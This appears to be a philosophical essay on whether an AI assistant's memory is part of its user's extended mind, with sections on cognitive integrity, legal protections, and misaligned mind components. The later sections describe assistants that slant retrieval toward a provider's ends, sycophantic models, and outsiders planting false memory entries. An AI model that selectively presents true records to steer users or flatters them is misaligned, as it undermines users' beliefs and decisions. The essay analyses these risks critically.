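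In another of Gertler's cases, Otto programs a robot with the notebook's contents. She argues that if stored beliefs can cause behaviour directly, the robot's movements would count as Otto's behaviour. This becomes a practical question when an assistant books a table from a saved preference. A defender of the extended mind can reply that a stored belief produces a person's action only through that person's own thinking or control, and the user may not have been thinking about dinner. That limit is sensible, but it treats the booking as the work of something other than the user.

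Each of these cases is a bigger problem for the extended view when an assistant replaces the notebook. Gertler's own position, though, has the awkward consequence that someone who is fast asleep and not dreaming has no beliefs in the strict sense. Clark objects that this shrinks the self to a bundle of passing states. Gertler replies that such states can belong together because they come from the same body, just as cars belong together because they come from the same factory. This explains why Inga's thoughts are all hers, but it is just as hard to deny that she knows where the museum is while she sleeps.

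### Who starts the search

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, raise two further problems, which concern a language model's external memory rather than a human user's. They built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. An app searches a store of 58 of his publications and adds relevant passages to the prompt of a GPT model, which then writes the answer. They ask whether the store extends the model as Otto's notebook extends Otto.

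The redundancy problem arose when Smart and colleagues switched off the search and told the model to impersonate Clark. It still answered some questions well, presumably because his work was in its training data. Otto, by contrast, has the museum's address only in his notebook. Smart and colleagues therefore imagine Inga using a notebook even though she could remember the address. They see no reason to treat her differently from Otto as long as the entry guides what she does. If she read the entry but relied on her own memory instead, they would not count it as part of her belief.

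People still remember some of what they offload, so a user's memory and the assistant's record normally overlap. For example, the assistant may have a record of which camera a user owns while she still remembers it herself. She doesn't rely on the record until she forgets, and by then she can no longer check it against her own memory.

The agency problem is about who starts the search. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. Digital Andy's model never starts a search, since the app takes the question, searches the store, calls the model and receives the answer. Smart and colleagues point out that one could as easily call the model an extension of the app. They conclude that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system, although they note in a footnote that this is the lead author's view and that the three of them disagree on how much the problem matters.

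The problem arises when the assistant brings up the dentist's address unasked, but not when the user asks for it, because then she starts the search herself. Smart and colleagues discuss a version of the story in which George looks things up for Otto. They think Otto might still hold the beliefs if George was answering a request or anticipating what Otto needed. Ordinary memory gives this some support, since Inga may pass a bakery and suddenly remember, without trying to, that she has run out of bread.

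In active retrieval, the model decides when its own knowledge is insufficient and searches the store. Smart and colleagues think this removes the agency problem for the model, because it now acts more like Otto. But if the model is like Otto, the store is a better candidate for the model's memory than for the user's, which weakens the case for counting it as part of the user's mind.

In a related objection, the philosopher Keith Butler argued that the brain always has final control, so a notebook can't be part of the system that does the thinking. Clark answered that Inga's stored memories don't have final control either. This answer works for a passive store, but an assistant that decides what to look up and what to leave out has taken over some of the control, so the comparison with Inga's stored memories no longer covers everything the assistant does.

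### An assistant with a job to do

Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out actions for a user, in line with her expectations. By "agent" they mean something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in a goal-directed and autonomous way. They don't claim that such an agent has beliefs or desires. They accept that an assistant can provide memory or planning for its user, but deny that it is merely a collection of such aids. They argue that, unlike a notebook, it has enough autonomy to act against people's expectations.

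The word "merely" leaves room for an assistant to be an agent and also hold some of the user's beliefs. Socially extended cognition, the view that other people can be part of a person's mind, would lead us to expect this. Clark and Chalmers had already allowed that one partner in a very interdependent couple could hold some of the other's beliefs. So being an agent does not in itself prevent an assistant from being part of the user's mind.

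Clark thinks other people only rarely qualify as part of one's mind, since we usually weigh what they tell us. An assistant may qualify more easily, because in Jones and colleagues' experiment people trusted AI advisers more often than human ones. But trusting a partner's memory doesn't make everything the partner does part of one's own thinking. If Inga's husband remembers all the birthdays, she may believe through him that her niece's is in May, but if he suggests a present, the idea is his. Similarly, an assistant's record of the dentist's address may count as the user's belief, but its choice of restaurant is not the user's thinking.

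A different version of the social view treats the group as the thinker. Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on a large ship, argued that a team can remember things that no single member does. By the same reasoning, a user and her assistant would together know what is in her diary, but it wouldn't follow that she knows it herself. Rupert also doubts that we understand well enough what it would be for a group to have a mental state. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) instead claims that an assistant acting for someone helps to constitute her "contextual sphere". This claim is about her relational self, the self she has in her dealings with others, and it could be true even if none of the assistant's records were among her beliefs.

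### Degrees of integration

Several philosophers have looked for something between a tool and a part of the mind. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold use the term "AI extender" for an AI system that is coupled to a person and improves her thinking, but only as long as she has it. They place extenders on a scale between separate systems that people use only loosely and skills people have absorbed so fully that they no longer need the tool. Their definition allows for losing an extender to leave a person worse off than before she had it, as happened to the students in Lu and colleagues' study who unexpectedly lost their list.

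This notion fits a careful user, who can depend heavily on an assistant even if she checks its answers. But it measures only dependence, and a person can depend on a human colleague in the same way.

"Midtended" cognition, a term that comes from *Transforming Agency* (2024), applies to making things together with a generative system. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo start from a speaker who can't find the right word for a philosopher's prose. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker takes it up as the word she wanted. Midtention occurs when a system's contributions become part of what a person intentionally creates and she keeps some sense of being its author. They describe two dimensions:

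- Depth is the size of the pieces that pass back and forth. Whole paragraphs or pictures make a conversation, while single words or notes make midtention.
- Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever read or written.

Memory gives an assistant more context to draw on (width) but doesn't make its exchanges with the user more fine-grained (depth), so most chats remain conversations, however well it knows the user. An email program that used the same records to finish her sentences would be a better example of midtention. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo find such cases closer to social thinking than to Otto's notebook, but they also deny that current systems are autonomous agents. Their notion is useful for questions of authorship but less so for questions of belief, since people may adopt a suggested word because it matches what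 they meant or, as Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo admit, out of laziness.

Richard Heersmink replaces the yes-or-no question with eight dimensions along which a person and an object can be more or less integrated. The comparison below applies them to the notebook and to assistants, based on earlier evidence about the assistants.

| Dimension | Otto's notebook | An assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|
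| Flow of information | Otto writes and reads | The user and the software both write; the software selects what she sees |
| Reliability of access | Good while he carries it | Usually good, but a search can miss a stored fact |
| Durability | Lasts as long as he keeps it | May last years, but the provider can convert or delete it |
| Trust | Very high | Often high, with large differences between people |
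| Ease of use without attention | High after long practice | High almost from the start |
| Ease of understanding | High, since he wrote it | Clear sentences, with little sign of where they came from |
| Fit to the individual | He fits it to himself | The software does much of the fitting |
| Change in the user's own thinking | He relies on looking things up | She may remember less and accept more |

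Heersmink's scheme is more useful for comparing cases than for deciding whether an object has become part of a mind, which no total score would show. It also depends on the object being passive. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo discuss a smart tennis racket that corrects a player's swing so smoothly that she doesn't notice. If she forgets she is holding an ordinary racket, that is a sign that it does what she intends. The smart racket can feel just as natural while it changes what she does. Likewise, an assistant that scores high for ease and fit may be doing what its user intends, or it may be changing what the user does without the user noticing.

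### Where the answer makes a difference

Full extension is most defensible for a plain fact that the user has accepted, can easily retrieve and trusts without checking. Even then, the embedded view explains her behaviour about as well, and the choice between them depends on how much one thinks a theory of belief should explain. Traits that the assistant has inferred about her and she has never seen are not part of her mind on any plausible version of the conditions. New advice and bookings made on her behalf are better described as the work of a second agent, in Gabriel and colleagues' modest sense of "agent".

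Suppose again that somebody alters the dentist's address overnight. Only the extended view implies that the user has a false belief before she wakes up. Likewise, only the extended view supports the claim that somebody who deletes the record has destroyed part of her memory. An embedded theorist would say they had damaged something she depends on. This difference could affect how serious the wrong is, and perhaps what the law should call it.

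Most of the practical consequences are the same whether the assistant is part of the mind, a tool it uses or a second agent. The next day she asks for the address, believes what she reads and goes to the wrong street. The error is no easier for her to catch if the record was only a tool, and anyone who can write to the store has the same influence over her. If the assistant is a second agent, we can also ask whether it was doing what she had asked of it, a question that doesn't apply to the notebook or the room.

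## Cognitive integrity and what counts as a breach of it

If somebody changes a dentist's address in an assistant's memory, the user goes to the wrong street whether or not the record was part of her mind. Whoever changed it has wasted her time and has also decided what she believes. Philosophers and lawyers discuss this kind of wrong as interference with mental integrity or, more recently, cognitive integrity, but they have not agreed on a definition of either term.

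### How writers use the two terms

Mental integrity, an older term than cognitive integrity, is modelled on bodily integrity, the principle behind the rule that a doctor needs a patient's consent to treat her. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) similarly describes a right against certain kinds of interference with the mind without consent. Most writers would accept that much, but they disagree about which kinds count. In an influential 2014 proposal, Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel gave subliminal images, spiked drinks and magnetic stimulation of the brain as examples. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) surveys later accounts, many of which respond to neurotechnology (devices that read or change brain activity).

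Ienca and Andorno hold that the right to mental integrity protects only against harmful and unauthorised manipulation of signals in the brain. Lavazza defines mental integrity much more broadly, as a person's mastery of her mental states and brain data. Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues, in *The mystery of mental integrity*, call the literature inconclusive and propose that the threat comes from technologies that bypass a person's reasoning and reliably alienate her from her own mental states. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, counts an influence as a breach only if it is significant, bypasses reasoning, happens without informed consent and causes mental harm, which can be suffering or the loss of some mental capacity.

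These definitions give different answers about a false appointment that an outsider plants in an assistant's memory.

| Definition | Is the planted appointment a breach? |
|---|---|
| Ienca and Andorno | No, because nobody manipulated signals in the user's brain |
| Lavazza | Yes, if the record is one of her mental states |
| Zohny and colleagues | Probably not, because she would take the false belief for her own |
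| Cassinadri | Yes, if the record is part of her mind and the change does real harm |

Tampering poses a problem for Zohny and colleagues' definition, because the better it works, the less alienated the user will feel. Lavazza's definition is based on control over one's own mind, and according to *A healthcare approach to mental integrity* (2024), such definitions make mental integrity indistinguishable from autonomy.

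Writers use "cognitive integrity" even more loosely. In *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025), it is the security goal of keeping an AI system's reasoning accurate despite inputs designed to corrupt it. Temple University's Cognitive Integrity Lab studies whose judgment lies behind a piece of work, for example whether a student thought through their own essay. *The First Infrastructure of Intelligence* (2026) uses the term for the capacity of both people and AI-mediated systems to keep attention, trust and decisions well calibrated under pressure.

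*Why we turn to AI systems* (2026), by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, comes closest to the case of a person and her assistant. It defines cognitive integrity as the capacity to engage autonomously in processes such as attention and decision-making, and to act on one's own goals "rather than being steered by external systems". It accepts that people always influence one another, but requires that a person could in principle notice the influence, weigh it against her goals and contest it.

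Cognitive integrity has no settled definition, so this section uses a working one. **A person has cognitive integrity to the extent that her beliefs and aims depend on her own evidence and ends, and are open to her correction.** A belief depends on her evidence if it would probably have been different had her evidence been different. It is open to her correction if she could change it on finding a reason to. A breach is anything that prevents either condition from being met, and many breaches are small. The definition applies whether an assistant is part of the user's mind or a tool outside it, because it can determine what she believes in either case.

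### Accuracy, autonomy, privacy and unaided ability

Twin Otto mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. His belief is false, but his integrity is intact, because he was trying to record what he had learned and can cross out the entry when he finds no museum there.

A robber who makes a woman hand over her phone at knifepoint overrides her autonomy, in the ordinary sense of running her own life. But her cognitive integrity remains intact, because her beliefs still respond to her evidence and she still wants to keep her phone. Conversely, Zohny and colleagues point out that a patient might freely choose electrical brain stimulation that leaves her alienated from her own mental states. Her autonomous choice may then reduce her integrity.

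Cassinadri distinguishes integrity from privacy with cases of "brainjacking", the unauthorised control of an electronic brain implant. An attacker who over-stimulates a patient's brain without knowing anything about him harms his mind without invading his privacy. Hackers who copy brain data from a cloud server invade privacy but may change nothing in anyone's mind. Secretly reading a user's assistant memory also invades her privacy, but may change nothing in her mind unless she finds out and starts censoring her own thoughts.

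Integrity also differs from being able to manage alone. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who has become very good at getting around a city with a navigation app and would be nearly helpless without it. As long as the app sends her where she wants to go and she can overrule it, her integrity has not suffered. CFG would be more concerned about her, because it includes the exercise and development of a person's own capacities in cognitive integrity and warns that people lose abilities they stop using. That worry is reasonable, but it is clearer to treat the loss of abilities separately from the loss of integrity. Otto has lost much of his unaided memory, and if that were enough to destroy his integrity, it would not matter to his integrity whether his notebook stayed accurate or a stranger rewrote it every night.

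### Five hard cases

**The tampered notebook.** Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would believe an address planted in his notebook before he read it, but the answer affects only when his integrity is breached. The breach happens when the intruder writes the address if Otto believes it immediately, or when Otto reads it if he believes it only then. In both cases he believes the address because an intruder chose it, not because of anything he had learned.

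Suppose the intruder writes "51st Street" in a perfect imitation of Otto's handwriting. The notebook is now identical to Twin Otto's, and both men walk to the wrong street, but only Otto has suffered a breach. Integrity therefore depends on how an entry got into the store, which nobody can tell by looking at the page. Of the four conditions, only past endorsement has anything to do with an entry's origin.

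Otto has quarrelled with his brother. He writes in his notebook that they have made up, knowing that he will forget the quarrel and believe the note. Nobody else has interfered, and the entry serves his own aim of sparing himself pain. But it contradicts his evidence, and after he forgets, he will have no reason to correct it. Under the working definition, Otto has breached his own cognitive integrity.

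Even so, nobody may have wronged Otto. Cassinadri argues that when people give informed consent to something that undermines their own mental integrity, they waive part of their right to it, so nobody has violated that right. Otto seems free to consent to one comforting note, although he won't remember consenting when he later reads it. A notebook full of such notes would be more troubling, because he would lose most of his control over his own life. Cassinadri tentatively treats the capacity to control one's own mind as something nobody may give away.

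Suppose a user tells her assistant that her dentist is on Oak Street, a bug stores "Elm Street", and the provider later fixes the record without telling her. The fix restores the connection between the record and what she said, so it repairs her cognitive integrity if it affects it at all. The case is different if she did say "Elm Street" and the provider replaces it, again without telling her, with an address from an online directory. The new address may well be right, but it now rests on the provider's evidence instead of hers, and she has no chance to object that the directory is out of date.

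In Duncan Pritchard's similar example of the broken thermometer, which Clark adapted for Temp2, the resulting beliefs about the temperature are true only because a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to fit them. In the directory case, a short notice to the user would remove most of the problem, since she could then weigh the change like any other news.

Tesink and colleagues imagine someone tearing the page with the museum's address out of Otto's notebook just after Otto says he wants to go there. They argue that if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, tearing out the page could infringe his right to mental integrity, just as interfering with the memory circuits in Inga's brain would infringe hers.

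Under the working definition, it matters what the gap leads Otto to believe. If he sees a torn edge, he knows that something is missing and can ask a passer-by. Someone has wronged him and taken away something he could do, but his remaining beliefs still fit his evidence. A deletion from an assistant's memory leaves no visible sign. If a user once told her assistant that a certain painkiller made her ill, and has since forgotten, she may ask whether she has ever reacted badly to a medicine after somebody has deleted the record. The assistant finds nothing and answers no, so the deletion leads her to a false and possibly dangerous belief.

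An assistant correctly infers that its user fears failure in career decisions and records this in a profile she has never seen. She doesn't believe this about herself, because she has never considered it, but the entry can affect the advice she gets about a job offer and therefore what she comes to believe about the job. She can't correct the entry because she doesn't know it exists.

A user can't inspect most of what influences her thinking inside her own brain, so a hidden profile can't breach her cognitive integrity just by being hidden, or nobody would have any. It matters more whether the profile changes when she does. If an entry calls her cautious, but she grows bolder and the software picks this up from her chats, her behaviour corrects the entry without her editing it. If the entry stays the same for years and the assistant keeps recommending the safe option, a description that was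 once accurate still influences her but no longer responds to changes in her. A right to inspect the profile would help in both cases.

### From damaged notebooks to injured persons

Near the end of their paper, Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. They don't argue for this, but the reasoning that later writers have supplied goes roughly as follows:

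1. Altering the physical basis of a person's mental states without her consent wrongs her in a way that damaging her property does not.
2. Some external stores are part of the physical basis of their owners' mental states.
3. It makes no moral difference in itself whether that physical basis is inside or outside the body.
4. So altering such a store without its owner's consent wrongs her in the same way as altering her brain.

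The philosopher Neil Levy defends an "ethical parity principle". Tesink and colleagues quote its strong version, which holds that because the mind extends into the environment, changing the external props people use for thinking is ethically on a par with changing their brains, other things being equal. Similarly, Chalmers writes in a passage quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* that if the extended mind thesis is right, stealing his smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft.

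Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, turn this into a legal argument. They define personal assault as intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental and other faculties. If devices can be such parts, deliberately compromising one can be an assault. They cite in support a British precedent that counts injury to any part of the body responsible for a person's mental faculties as bodily injury. But the precedent is explicitly about parts of the body, so a judge could follow it without extending it to laptops.

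Carter and Palermos compare two cases in which a hacker disables someone's laptop with the same malware. The first laptop is new. The second has been in use for two years, and its owner has rearranged the folders, set up shortcuts and adjusted it in many other ways to suit how he works. Carter and Palermos conclude that the hacker has damaged the first owner's property but assaulted the second owner.

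Carter and Palermos count a device as part of someone's thinking only if the two interact continuously, each affecting the other. They therefore exclude phone numbers on a SIM card and items on a shopping list, which people simply store and look up. This is odd for assistants, because a plain fact, such as the dentist's address, is the kind of record that best meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions, yet it looks much like a phone number on a SIM card. A long working conversation with the assistant would better meet Carter and Palermos's test, although its contents are much less like beliefs the user already held.

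To the objection that a laptop can be replaced and a body cannot, Carter and Palermos reply that bionic limbs may one day be replaceable too, and that deliberately destroying someone's leg would still be more than property damage. They concede that a new laptop with restored software can already work just like the old one, so they are more concerned about attacks on online accounts and backups, where an assistant's records are also stored.

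Their most persuasive case is Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born seeing only in shades of grey and has a device fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off his head. Carter and Palermos ask us to imagine that they had damaged the device and scrambled his perception of colour. Calling this mere property damage does seem wrong, but the device is anchored in bone, so ordinary concern for his body may explain much of that reaction. They conclude only that extended assault deserves serious consideration, not that the law should adopt it.

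Tesink and colleagues also argue that if prisoners' phones are part of their minds, imprisonment directly removes part of the mind by taking the phone away, even if a prisoner suffers no further mental effects. A critic could take this consequence as a reason to doubt the extended mind thesis, which Tesink and colleagues don't themselves defend.

They also limit their argument to physical changes in whatever realises a mental state. The argument therefore covers a hacker who edits the dentist's address, but it doesn't obviously cover an assistant that leaves the address unchanged and fails to mention it, even though this may mislead the user just as badly.

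### Does it matter where the mind ends?

Several critics reject the claim that location makes no moral difference. According to Tesink and colleagues, DeMarco and Ford point out that external parts are easier to replace and that consciousness is internal. Tom Buller argues that even if the mind extends, the person who matters morally remains tied to the body and its sensations. Buller (2025), in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, also describes the ordinary view behind much of the alarm about brain devices, that the mind is private, internal and at risk from outside intervention. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, worries that rethinking mental privacy, mental integrity and personal integrity to fit extended minds could blur distinctions that ought to be kept.

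A simpler objection is that we don't need the extended mind thesis to explain why such interference is serious. Stealing a blind man's guide dog is much worse than stealing a pet of the same price because he depends on the dog to get around, even if it isn't part of his mind. Telakivi and colleagues say more generally that a person's agency depends on her tools whether they are part of her thinking or only influence it. They also cite work by Cassinadri and by Farina and Lavazza in a continuing debate about whether moral considerations should help decide where the mind ends.

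Ruiz Rivera's *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition* examines the idea that extended cognition has an advantage because it could better fit our moral and legal judgments about damaged devices. This fit would be weak support for extended cognition if people's dependence on their devices explains the same judgments equally well.

Rita Leggett, who has epilepsy, had a brain implant that warned her of coming seizures. She came to feel that it was part of her and that it had given her new abilities. After several years the manufacturer, which was short of money, had it removed against her wishes, and she suffered lasting distress. Tesink and colleagues argue that if the mind is only in the brain, removing the implant may have infringed her mental integrity because of the distress it caused, but if the implant was part of her mind, removing it was in itself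 an infringement.

Cassinadri adds another patient from the same trial with the same kind of implant. She had never thought of herself as epileptic, and the device made her feel sick all the time and not in control. Both implants were close to the brain, constantly interacted with it and were important to how the patient functioned. Cassinadri concludes that these conditions may be enough to extend a mind but not a self, and he would protect only devices that extend both.

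The comparison seems to favour the simpler explanation. Removing the device wronged Leggett but might have been a relief to the other patient. The difference is explained by what the device did for each woman and whether she wanted it, not by how closely it was connected to her brain. A defender of extended minds can reply that a device is part of a person only if she accepts it. But then her acceptance explains why removing it wrongs her, and it could explain that even if the device were only a tool.

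The two explanations differ when nobody suffers consequences. Suppose a hacker changes the dentist's address at midnight and changes it back at five, while the user sleeps. On the extended view, he has replaced one of her beliefs for five hours. On the dependence view, he has trespassed and put her at risk, but he hasn't affected her mind. Most people would probably find the second description more natural, though someone already convinced by Otto's case could accept the first.

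Cassinadri also considers what to do when a device that is part of someone's mind begins to manipulate her. He gives the biological person priority, because the device has moral importance only through her. So if she wanted to delete the records kept by a company's software, the company could not object that they had become part of her extended mind.

### Would a software update be an assault?

Even if altering an external store can amount to assault, most of the updates that providers make to millions of people's software would not qualify, because Carter and Palermos's definition requires intentional harm. A careless update that scrambled people's records might be negligent, but it wouldn't be an assault. Users also consent to updates in general, although this hardly shows that they accept every particular change.

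Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* reports a broader version of the worry from Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel. They object that a right to mental integrity would demand too much, because people are not generally bound to avoid influencing each other's minds. They also think such a right may be superfluous, since more familiar rights already provide the same protection.

Cassinadri answers the first complaint by comparing mental influence with touch. Accidentally touching someone's hair doesn't violate her bodily integrity, and a perfume that slightly affects her mood is equally trivial, but one that made everyone fall in love with the chemist who wore it would not be. He applies the same idea to "Cloud-Otto", who relies on a smartphone as Otto relies on his notebook. A tiny change to an app's settings does him no harm, but erasing the recordings that someone with Alzheimer's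 uses to remember her own life story would seriously harm her.

Between these extremes, Thomas Douglas suggests looking at how many mental states an interference affects, how central they are, and how large and lasting the change is. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel object that this still gives no clear threshold. They are right, but the law often has to judge seriousness by degree, and few people think bodily integrity is meaningless because nobody can say exactly how hard a shove has to be to violate it.

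Updates to an assistant's memory raise a concern on Douglas's first measure because they can affect all of a user's records at once. When Anthropic converted its users' memories, it offered an export, so people who noticed a loss in time could correct it. A conversion that dropped entries without telling users and left no copy could breach their integrity even if the company meant well.

### What the law protects

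Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for "physical and mental integrity", and Article 17 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities protects the same thing. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights covers psychological integrity as part of the right to respect for private life. Tesink and colleagues point out that none of these sources defines mental integrity, and a UN special rapporteur has noted that case law hasn't clearly defined the scope of the right either.

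None of these provisions mentions external devices as parts of the mind. The Charter doesn't define where the mind ends, so a court could in principle apply Article 3 to a notebook or an assistant's records, but it would first have to accept a disputed philosophical theory. When Carter and Palermos wrote, they knew of no precedent for treating harm to a device as personal assault. The closest they found was *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction that relied on a warrantless search of a man's phone. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". But the case concerned searching a phone rather than altering its contents, so it is a better precedent for privacy than for integrity.

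Legal writers in 2026 have focused more on what AI systems do to their users. In MediaLaws' *When the brain is the target*, Alessandro Mantelero argues that addictive chatbots and social networks can interfere with mental integrity by changing how the brain works. He notes that the right to mental integrity, unlike freedom of thought, is not absolute, so some interference with it may be lawful. He also criticises UNESCO's 2025 treatment of brain interfaces as characteristic of neurotechnology, since chatbots can affect the brain without physical contact.

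The Charter is also hard to use against a company because, as CFG explains, it binds states but doesn't directly bind platforms, and it contains no operational standard for mental integrity. A user whose provider had tampered with her records would usually need a more specific law. IEP Bocconi's *Europe’s AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* calls for new constitutional and criminal protections for the mind. CFG's *Cognitive integrity* argues instead that many of the necessary laws already exist and that regulators should enforce them together, with cognitive integrity as a shared standard. It also proposes using the Digital Fairness Act to recognise that every user is vulnerable to some degree, not only children and other designated groups.

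The most directly relevant rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The rule concerns the effect on the person, so it applies whether or not the system is part of her mind. But the decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Mantelero thinks the worst cases of chatbot addiction clearly meet this threshold. An assistant that nudged its user towards one restaurant chain a few times a month probably would not, even if it did so for years.

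## What it means for a component of the mind to be misaligned

AI researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour serves ends other than the ones it ought to serve. A component of a person's extended mind is misaligned if the way it selects or shapes information systematically serves ends that person does not share. For example, an assistant that steered its user towards one restaurant chain a few times a month would be misaligned, even though every restaurant it suggested could be real, open and to her taste. It would probably break no law, and she might never notice.

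### Error, tampering and misalignment

Suppose a user asks her assistant about trains to her sister's town, and it doesn't mention the cheapest one. The software may have missed it by accident. If it misses expensive trains as often as cheap ones, the error is random and nobody gains from it, just as nobody gained when Twin Otto wrote down the wrong street.

Alternatively, an outsider may have changed what the store contains, so that the assistant correctly retrieves the stored timetable but the timetable is false. This is tampering, and outsiders have done it to real AI assistants by planting entries in their memories.

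A component of the mind can be misaligned without any error or outside tampering. For example, the provider might earn a commission on expensive tickets and have tuned the software to favor them. Every record is then correct and the software works as its makers intended, but the user keeps paying too much.

One missing train is not enough to tell which of these has happened. Over hundreds of journeys, a misaligned assistant's omissions will keep favouring the same party, unlike random errors. A bug that dropped every appointment after six in the evening would also be systematic, but if it served nobody's ends, it would be only a defect. Tampering can also cause misalignment if the outsider changes how the software chooses among records, and not just the contents of one record.

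Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. A model can therefore come to tend towards pleasing answers even though no one at the company intended it. The model has a goal only in the limited sense that a thermostat does, because its behaviour keeps moving towards whatever the training rewarded.

### Trust without trustworthiness

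Clark and Chalmers's conditions do not exclude a misaligned component. The argument for this is short:

1. An outside resource can be part of a person's mind if she regularly uses it, can easily get its information and accepts that information without first checking it. On the strictest version, she must also have consciously accepted each entry earlier.
2. These conditions concern her use of the resource and her trust in it. None of them concerns whose ends it serves.
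3. A process that selects among her records can serve someone else's ends without making her use it less or trust it less.
4. So a resource can meet all of the conditions and still be misaligned.

The strictest version does not help, because past endorsement applies only to individual entries. A user may have endorsed every record in the store without ever endorsing how the software chooses among them.

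A defender of the extended mind could reject the first premise by adding trustworthiness to the list of conditions, but this would hold the notebook to a standard that the brain doesn't meet. If Inga remembers her successes better than her failures, her memory is slanted, but it is still her memory. The new condition also wouldn't protect users, because they would rely on the assistant as before, even if we no longer called it part of their minds.

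The third premise is about how people behave, and it could be false in some cases. A component that served other people's ends might disappoint its owner so often that she stopped trusting it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, trust in a bad adviser fell once people learned which of its answers were wrong. But a one-sided selection of true records contains no wrong answers, so she could notice the slant only by finding out what the software had left out.

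Margondai and colleagues list manipulation through the device among the risks that distinguish AI extenders from notebooks and calculators, along with dependency and the loss of the skill the device replaces. They drop the condition of automatic endorsement, but we could keep it and accept its consequences. A store works like memory because its owner accepts its contents without checking them, which also lets a misaligned store influence its owner.

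### How part of a person can work against her

A part of a person's mind can be misaligned with her, because people do not always want what their parts bring about, even when the part is in the brain. So if an assistant's memory belongs to the user's mind, it does not follow that the assistant's ends are hers.

A man with a compulsion may wash his hands forty times a day. The urge comes from his own brain, but he fights it and wants to be rid of it. Telakivi and colleagues describe a similar case in which Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, bullies his teammates during attacks of anxiety. He usually tries to resist, and his coach blames the condition rather than him. Ilari then gets a smartwatch that detects an attack early and reminds him to take calming steps. The watch serves his ends, while something inside his head works against them. Whether a component is inside the skull therefore does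 not determine whose ends it serves.

Telakivi and colleagues also distinguish whether a tool is part of a person's thinking from whether it is part of her as an agent. The second depends on whether she is in control or something is manipulating her. A misaligned memory could therefore be part of her thinking even if its choices are not hers.

Such a memory would work more like self-deception. A father who can't bear to think that his son steals may notice every sign of the boy's honesty and overlook the missing money. Everything he notices is true, but his belief goes wrong because he selects what to notice without realizing it, though the wish behind the selection is his own.

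A misaligned component serves an end that the person would reject, as a compulsion does. It also works through a selection that she doesn't notice, as self-deception does, whereas the compulsive hand-washer knows that he has a problem. It differs from both in that somebody else can adjust it and profit from it.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, is harder to classify because the user may enjoy the agreement and so, in one sense, get what she wants. It helps to ask what she is trying to do. On the morning of a marathon, a runner might tell her assistant to remind her only of her good races. That selection is one-sided, but it is aligned because she chose it for her own purpose. If she later asks whether she is fit enough for an ultramarathon and gets the same good races, the selection no longer serves her purpose.

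In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that because AI takes part in a person's thinking, alignment has to come from the person and the AI regulating each other, not from constraining an external system. They also say that AI influences attention before conscious deliberation begins. This is a problem for mutual regulation, at least on the user's side, because she can't regulate a selection that is over before she starts to think. They address engineers and regulators as well as users, but their position paper gives little reason to abandon outside constraint. Unlike a hand-washer's compulsion, the assistant's software belongs to a company that can be held responsible for it.

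### Ten remarks about a job

An example shows how much selection alone can affect a decision. Over a year, a user makes ten remarks to her assistant that bear on whether she should leave her job. Five favour leaving, such as "I dread Mondays", and five favour staying, such as "I'd miss my team". She has forgotten most of them when she asks the assistant to help her decide.

Suppose each remark has a likelihood ratio of 2. This means that she would be twice as likely to make a remark of the first sort if leaving were right for her as if staying were, and the reverse for the second sort. If she starts from even odds, then after *f* remarks for leaving and *a* against, the odds in favour of leaving are

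2<sup>*f*</sup> × (1/2)<sup>*a*</sup> = 2<sup>*f* − *a*</sup> to 1.

Together, the ten remarks give odds of 2<sup>0</sup>, or 1 to 1, so she should think it 50% likely that leaving is right. If the software retrieves four remarks for leaving and one against, the odds become 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. No entry is false, and she accepted each one when she said it.

The table lists the other possible results of retrieving five of the ten remarks, with the chance of each if the software picked at random.

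| Retrieved for and against leaving | Odds for leaving | Probability that leaving is right | Chance of this under random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 4 and 1 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 9.9% |
| 3 and 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 39.7% |
| 2 and 3 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 39.7% |
| 1 and 4 | 1 to 8 | 11% | 9.9% |
| 0 and 5 | 1 to 32 | 3% | 0.4% |

A random selection would mislead her too, but equally often in each direction. About 10% of the time, it would favour leaving by at least four to one, so a single lopsided reminder doesn't prove misalignment. The same slant in three unrelated decisions in a row would occur by chance only about once in 900 times, so chance would be a poor explanation for it.

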